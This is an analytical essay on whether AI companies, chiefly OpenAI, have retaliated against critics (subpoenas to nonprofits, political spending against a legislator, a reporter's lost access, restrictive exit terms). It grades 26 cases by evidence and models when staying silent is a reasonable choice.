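Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, legislators who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would learn to expect an attack. He was interpreting the network's strategy from outside, though. The network may also have chosen Bores because a bill's main sponsor usually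 does more than a co-sponsor to get the next one passed.

It is unclear whether Leading the Future meant the campaign as retaliation. There is no sign that OpenAI was retaliating, because nobody has shown that the company paid for the campaign or chose its target. The donations are better evidence of what Brockman and the other donors wanted than of what OpenAI wanted.

Leading the Future is known for attacking candidates, and no advertising campaign by the network against a nonprofit or an individual researcher has become public. It has spoken of a "vast force" that wants to slow down AI, but that is ordinary political rhetoric when no one is named. Advertisements against Encode or a safety researcher would be much harder to defend than those against Bores, since neither is running for Congress.

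### Karen Hao's three years without interviews

In 2019 Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spent three days inside OpenAI for the first profile of the company. Her 2020 article described OpenAI as secretive despite its praise of openness, and said it seemed likely to develop the commercial aims it denied having. Hao said in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025) that OpenAI was "deeply unhappy" and refused to speak to her for three years.

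When Karen Hao began work on the book *Empire of AI*, OpenAI agreed to cooperate even though she told the company that she would be critical. It withdrew after almost six months of talks. Just before publication, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two books about it, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He said that these two authors were trying to get things right, while some other people were "so intent on twisting things".

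OpenAI's help to Hagey and Vance doesn't show that it would help only friendly authors. Hagey's *The Optimist* includes an unflattering account of Altman misleading Ilya Sutskever about another director. Hao gave an ordinary reason for the reversal in an interview, Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). She thought OpenAI was annoyed that she had emailed its employees directly, and that it no longer felt it needed her book because others were under way.

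OpenAI let her in for three days, then stopped talking to her after she published a profile it disliked, while it continued to give interviews to other journalists. The account is hers alone, but the profile very probably caused the earlier silence. Whether that silence counts as retaliation depends on whether refusing an interview harms anyone.

### When withholding a favor is a harm

Refusing a reporter an interview, or a nonprofit a meeting or a grant, can be retaliation even though neither has a right to it, because they still lose something valuable. Fred Doyle, the teacher in *Mt. Healthy*, had no tenure, but his school board still couldn't drop him for his protected speech.

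But an interview is also the company's own speech, and a rule against refusing interviews would force it to keep talking to everyone it had ever talked to. In *Baltimore Sun v. Ehrlich* (2006), a federal appeals court held that Maryland's governor did not unlawfully retaliate when he ordered state officials not to speak to two of the newspaper's journalists. The court reasoned that officials favor some reporters over others every day and that a reasonable reporter would not be deterred. A private company is certainly as free as a governor to refuse to speak to particular journalists.

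The court may have underestimated how much access matters to a reporter without a famous newspaper behind her. Hao told The Nerve that she was very early in her career when she wrote the profile. Losing access to a major company on her beat for three years was more than a petty slight, and a colleague who heard about it might well soften a critical paragraph. Refusing one interview or declining to help with a book isn't enough to count as retaliation, but a long refusal to deal with one journalist while talking to her competitors probably is. The three-year silence was therefore probably retaliation, though very mild.

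OpenAI's silence also failed. When Hao started contacting its employees for her book, she found that many had liked the profile and wanted to talk to her because of it. OpenAI's offer of cooperation held her back more than its silence did. She hesitated to approach people inside the company while she was negotiating for interviews, and later wondered whether OpenAI had been using the offer to limit whom she contacted.

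The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that a nonprofit that criticizes a funder always risks losing money. A researcher who accepts OpenAI's money can still criticize the company but takes on the same risk. Criticism doesn't automatically exclude a group from funding, since the OpenAI Foundation gave a grant to PICO California, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, and there is no sign that the foundation has refused any group for criticizing OpenAI. When OpenAI offered $2 million in late 2025 for research on AI's harms, some critics called it "grantwashing" and feared that even small grants would create conflicts of interest for researchers.

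### What outsiders can check

Political spending leaves the best evidence because super PACs must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can see who gave money, when, and which candidates it was used against. A researcher could compare how often Leading the Future opposed congressional candidates who had sponsored AI safety bills as legislators with how often it opposed those who had only voted for them. If it often opposed sponsors whose opponents held the same views, Kovacevich's explanation would look much stronger.

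The filings have gaps. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of the network's super PACs, including Think Big, used shell companies to conceal how they spent their money. The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Someone who wanted to pay for attacks on a researcher anonymously would find it easier to do so through the nonprofit than through a super PAC.

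Complaints to regulators are nearly as easy to check, because they make specific, dated allegations in writing, and the regulator may eventually say whether they were justified. Accusations about funding are also public, but the accused groups and their supposed backers hold the records that would prove or disprove them. CANI could answer many of the questions about itself by naming its donors, though they would lose some privacy.

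A refusal to engage leaves almost no evidence to examine. A press office doesn't have to give a reason for ignoring an email, and most reporters have had many emails ignored. The best outsiders could do is compare records. If ten reporters who cover AI recorded each request to a company and whether it answered, they could see whether the company stopped replying to one of them after a critical article but kept replying to the other nine.

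## Whether the record justifies critics' fear

A critic who decides to keep quiet about an AI company usually reasons something like this:

1. AI companies have retaliated against critics.
2. A critic like me is fairly likely to be a target.
3. The harm to me would outweigh the good my criticism does.
4. Silence would lower the risk.

So I should stay silent.

To use this argument properly, a critic has to weigh the harm by how much speaking raises its likelihood. Let *p* be her chance of suffering the harm if she speaks, *q* her chance of suffering it if she stays silent, *H* the size of the harm, and *B* the good her criticism would do. Silence is better when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *B*. She bears most of the harm while others get most of the good, so two critics in the same position can reasonably disagree about how large *B* is.

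The fear is common. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported in October 2025 that many nonprofit leaders would talk to a reporter only anonymously, to spare their groups from retaliation. The article attributes the fear both to OpenAI and to allegations by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Critics may be more afraid of a hostile government than of a company.

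### Premise 1: whether companies have retaliated

Most of the public argument over whether critics' fear is justified concerns OpenAI's subpoenas. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project say the company was trying to intimidate them. In a post that thezvi reproduces, former OpenAI director Helen Toner praised some of the company's safety research but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. OpenAI's Jason Kwon and its lawyer Ann O'Leary defended the subpoenas as a way to learn who funded the company's critics.

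Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right about the subpoenas, because a few clear cases at any company would be enough to support it. The table leaves out the US government's measures against Anthropic because an AI company was the target.

| Act | Kind of critic | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Research and campaign group | Documented |
| Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration over her memoir | Former employee | Documented |
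| Google dismissed Timnit Gebru with immediate effect | Employee | Probable |
| Sam Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board | Director | Probable |
| OpenAI demanded nonprofits' records on two safety bills | Campaign groups | Probable |
| Midjourney first banned Reid Southen | Independent tester | Probable |
| Midjourney banned Tim Boucher | Independent tester | Probable |
| OpenAI refused to speak to Karen Hao for three years | Reporter | Probable, very mild |
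| Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell | Employee | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner | Employee | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister | Employee | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | Employees | Ambiguous |
| xAI dismissed Devin Kim | Employee | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI demanded nonprofits' records on funders and governance | Campaign groups | Ambiguous |
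| OpenAI suggested that rivals were paying its opponents | Campaign groups | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI filed a complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Campaign group | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI filed a complaint about Alexander Oldham's ballot measures | Private citizen | Ambiguous |
| Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bounty rules | Security company | Ambiguous |
| Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores | Legislator | Ambiguous |
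| OpenAI demanded nonprofits' records on Elon Musk | Campaign groups | No sign |
| OpenAI threatened departing staff's equity | Former employees | No sign; a threat |
| OpenAI changed Joshua Achiam's job | Employee | No sign |
| OpenAI warned users who probed its o1 model's reasoning | Testers and customers | No sign |
| OpenAI paused early access to Sora | Artists | No sign |
| Anthropic used secret non-disparagement terms in severance agreements | Former employees | No sign |
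| OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts before March 2024 | Testers | No sign |

Eight of the 26 acts are documented or probable retaliation, so premise 1 is true.

The record supports critics' fear, but less strongly than they sometimes suggest. The two documented cases involve a social network and a memoir mostly about a social network. Altman's attempt to remove Toner failed, and Hao lost interviews. That leaves Gebru's dismissal, Midjourney's closure of two accounts and the questions about safety bills as the cases since 2020 in which an AI company probably did someone substantial harm for criticizing its AI work or lobbying to regulate it. The ambiguous cases, especially the dismissals at OpenAI, could add substantially to that list.

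### Premise 2: who is likely to be a target

thezvi thought OpenAI would do it again. Because Kwon defended the subpoenas when he could have apologized for them, thezvi concluded that they would be standard procedure in future. The seven known recipients all received theirs in 2025, so there is no public sign yet that he was right.

More prominent campaign groups were more likely to receive a subpoena. OpenAI subpoenaed at least one of the 60-odd organizations in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. If it subpoenaed no others, an ordinary member's chance was about 2 percent. But it also subpoenaed one of the two groups that published *The OpenAI Files*, and the group that organized an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. Calling a subpoena "fairly likely" is reasonable for the people who led the campaign in 2025, but greatly overstates the risk for anyone who only signed something.

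None of the eight documented and probable cases involves an outside evaluator with early or deeper model access. An evaluator who keeps quiet because of what happened to Encode is therefore relying on a case unlike her own. Encode was one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed while they were campaigning against its restructuring, and those groups had no model access to lose. METR's experience is more relevant to her. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR published an unwelcome review.

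Independent testers have more reason to worry, since Midjourney banned two of them soon after they publicized embarrassing results. Losing an account can also disrupt a tester's other projects, and Longpre and colleagues argued that this risk alone may deter researchers who depend on their accounts for other work.

#### Why so much of the record concerns OpenAI

OpenAI accounts for 15 of the 26 acts in the table. Either it treats critics worse than other companies do, or people watch it more closely.

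The grades give some support to the second explanation. Only three of OpenAI's 15 acts are graded as probable retaliation and none as documented, while five of the other 11 acts are graded as probable or documented. Heavy press attention would produce this pattern, because reporters write up even weak suspicions about OpenAI, whereas a smaller company like Midjourney tends to make the news only when the evidence is strong. The grades don't show that OpenAI treats its critics better than Midjourney does, since nobody has collected the weak suspicions about Midjourney.

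Press attention can't explain the whole difference, though. *Anonymous Sources*, published by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, describes 16 stories from March 2025 to February 2026 that relied largely on unnamed insiders. Seven are about OpenAI and six are about xAI. Reporters evidently had sources at or close to both companies, yet xAI appears only once in the table. The comparison is rough, because AIWI chose the stories and some of the sources on xAI were government officials.

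OpenAI also had unusual opportunities to retaliate. Its restructuring attracted dozens of organized opponents, and Musk's lawsuit gave its lawyers the power to subpoena them. Another company might have done the same in that position.

The shortage of cases at xAI and Meta shouldn't reassure their employees much. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether they had said explicitly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got 0, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The institute scored OpenAI well above Meta and xAI even though it is one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed.

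### Premise 3: whether the harm outweighs the good

Michael Page, the former litigator who examined the subpoenas, called them an "effective tax on criticism". James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect because they demanded so much information on behalf of such a powerful company.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract, believing he would lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI quotes him as saying that he wanted to remain able to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. Few people would give up that much to stay free to make criticisms they hadn't thought of yet, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to.

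An example with invented numbers shows why the same risk can justify silence for one group and not for another. A three-person nonprofit with no special access to an AI company's models and an evaluator that depends on that access each have a damaging report ready to publish. The nonprofit fears a broad subpoena, and the evaluator fears that the company will stop giving it models to test. Each would have to spend $40,000 on other work to do as much good as its report would.

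| Invented input | Nonprofit | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm if it publishes | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if the harm happens | $60,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Expected loss | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Value of publishing | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance above which silence is better | 67% | 1.7% |

The nonprofit should publish, but the evaluator should not. Both face the same probability of retaliation and would do the same amount of good by publishing, but the evaluator would lose more because it needs the company more.

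The last row also shows that better evidence would help the evaluator more than the nonprofit. The nonprofit could be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten and still be right to publish. The evaluator needs to know whether its risk is nearer 1 percent or 5 percent, but there are too few known episodes to determine that, or even to rule out 50 percent.

The result is less certain for a very small nonprofit. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 in the year before its subpoena, so a $60,000 bill might have closed it. Suppose such a bill has a one-in-five chance of closing a one-person group, and closing would destroy $500,000 worth of future work. The group's expected loss from a subpoena is then $160,000, and silence becomes the better choice once the chance of a subpoena passes 25 percent. Most critics face a much lower chance than that, but someone leading a campaign against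 a company in the middle of a lawsuit may not.

A free lawyer, like Encode's, could remove most of that loss. A small group planning to lead such a campaign should probably arrange legal help and insurance before it publishes anything, since Johnston found that no insurer would cover him afterward.

Publishing may be worth more than $40,000 to the evaluator. Publishing what it finds is its job, and if the public learned that it had hidden a bad result, people would have little reason to trust its good ones. If publishing were worth $150,000 to it, it should publish even at a 5 percent risk.

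### Premise 4: whether silence helps

Silence lowers the risk of retaliation because a company can't punish criticism it never hears. But people who stay silent can suffer the same harm for other reasons. OpenAI threatened the equity of departing employees regardless of what they thought of the company, and an automatic filter can close a tester's account before she publishes anything. If the evaluator in the example had a 2 percent chance of losing access even without publishing, staying silent would save it $72,000 instead of $120,000. The $72,000 is still more than its report is worth at the lower valuation.

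People who argue against staying silent often point out that attempts to silence critics have failed. Johnston said his subpoena "didn't work", but that it might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated. But Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Field that OpenAI uses lawyers, lobbyists and political money because it can, and that "sometimes it works".

OpenAI's exit terms are the best example of a failure. According to AIWI, Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of its publication. The company dropped the terms within a week, and Anthropic began removing its own non-disparagement terms soon afterward. Joshua Achiam, then still at OpenAI, recalled that everyone there had acted quickly to correct the mistake. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation against staff who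 raise concerns, although AIWI thinks its protections may not be legally binding.

OpenAI sent the subpoenas 15 months later, and Kwon, who had signed a letter containing the old exit terms, publicly defended the new demands. A reader of thezvi's post complained that Altman apologizes after every scandal and nothing changes. This is too harsh about the exit terms, which did change, but the embarrassment evidently didn't make OpenAI careful about the next group of critics.

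SB 53 is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI's subpoena of Encode backfired. Governor Newsom signed the bill before Calvin revealed that OpenAI had asked for all of Encode's records on the bill, so public anger at that request can't have helped it pass. The law's passage does show that the subpoena failed to stop a campaign Encode was already winning.

The subpoenas brought their recipients a great deal of publicity. According to AIWI, Toner's condemnation got about 30 million views. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the recipients, reposted NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) on its website. The Future of Life Institute, another recipient, had Johnston on its podcast that November for *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. He has also talked to the journalist Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter about subjects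 including the political spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Johnston has probably reached a larger audience since the subpoena than he ever had before.

The critics gained that audience, but they lost weeks of work and needed lawyers, and Johnston could no longer buy insurance. They also lost the larger fight over OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed 18 days after Calvin's post. Musk's attempt to have the courts undo it, which Fortune describes, failed in May 2026.

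However, the defeat isn't good evidence that the subpoenas worked. Two attorneys general let the restructuring proceed after obtaining commitments from OpenAI, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's case because he had missed a deadline. The subpoenas most plausibly helped OpenAI by distracting the press from the restructuring, as Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained. If she is right, some of the apparently damaging publicity about the subpoenas was useful to the company.

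None of this proves that criticizing a company is as safe as staying silent. Bad publicity makes retaliation more damaging to the company, which may lower the risk for the next critic, but a critic who has already been subpoenaed still has to respond.

Critics can also speak anonymously. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous disclosures from AI companies in the year to February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. Some had large effects. After an unnamed Meta employee exposed rules that let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, Meta revised them and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

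Anonymity offers only partial protection. AIWI cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team gave it published news articles, and it identified which employees had access to the leaked information.

### Hidden cases and uncounted tolerance

Someone who still favors silence can argue that the public cases are only a small part of what happens. OpenAI's exit agreements are the strongest evidence for this. The company had used them since at least 2017, and hundreds of people may have signed them, but the public did not learn about them until May 2024.

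Contracts can also silence an evaluator without any retaliation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work with AI companies under secrecy agreements and had no right to disclose its findings. Its terms have since become much better. But METR says the four companies in its 2026 pilot study of AI agents could still approve which non-public evidence appeared.

Even more retaliation could go unseen in hiring, because a company never has to explain why it didn't hire someone. Researchers who hope to work at an AI company may worry that public criticism will keep them from being hired. The few careers that outsiders can follow are mildly encouraging. Seven people signed the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn* under their own names, and AIWI reports that two of them, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Saunders had also testified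 to the US Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. But Anthropic may like people who criticize OpenAI, so these hires are better evidence about the industry as a whole than about whether a company forgives its own critics.

The opposing argument is that companies tolerate far more criticism than anyone counts, because reporters don't write stories about harsh reports that drew no retaliation. Google kept nearly all of the roughly 2,700 employees who signed the petition for Gebru, and academics regularly publish ways to defeat the companies' safety filters. According to a post that Kwon shared, OpenAI told its staff during the debate over SB 1047 that they were free to sign a petition supporting the bill. News stories alone would make the risk look much higher than it is, because they leave out many critics who were not punished.

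Much of the tolerated criticism was safe to begin with, and the people with the most to lose may have stayed out of it. Even so, the reply is convincing for campaign groups, because a company can't sue or subpoena a nonprofit in secret, and the nonprofit is usually free to tell a reporter. A few nonprofits may have kept quiet, but probably not dozens.

It is much less convincing for evaluators and job applicants, who might lose only an invitation or an offer they were never certain to get. A punishment that nobody else hears about frightens only its victim, so a company that wanted to scare evaluators in general would have to let word get around. OpenAI could keep its exit terms secret and still silence departing employees because it threatened each of them in writing.
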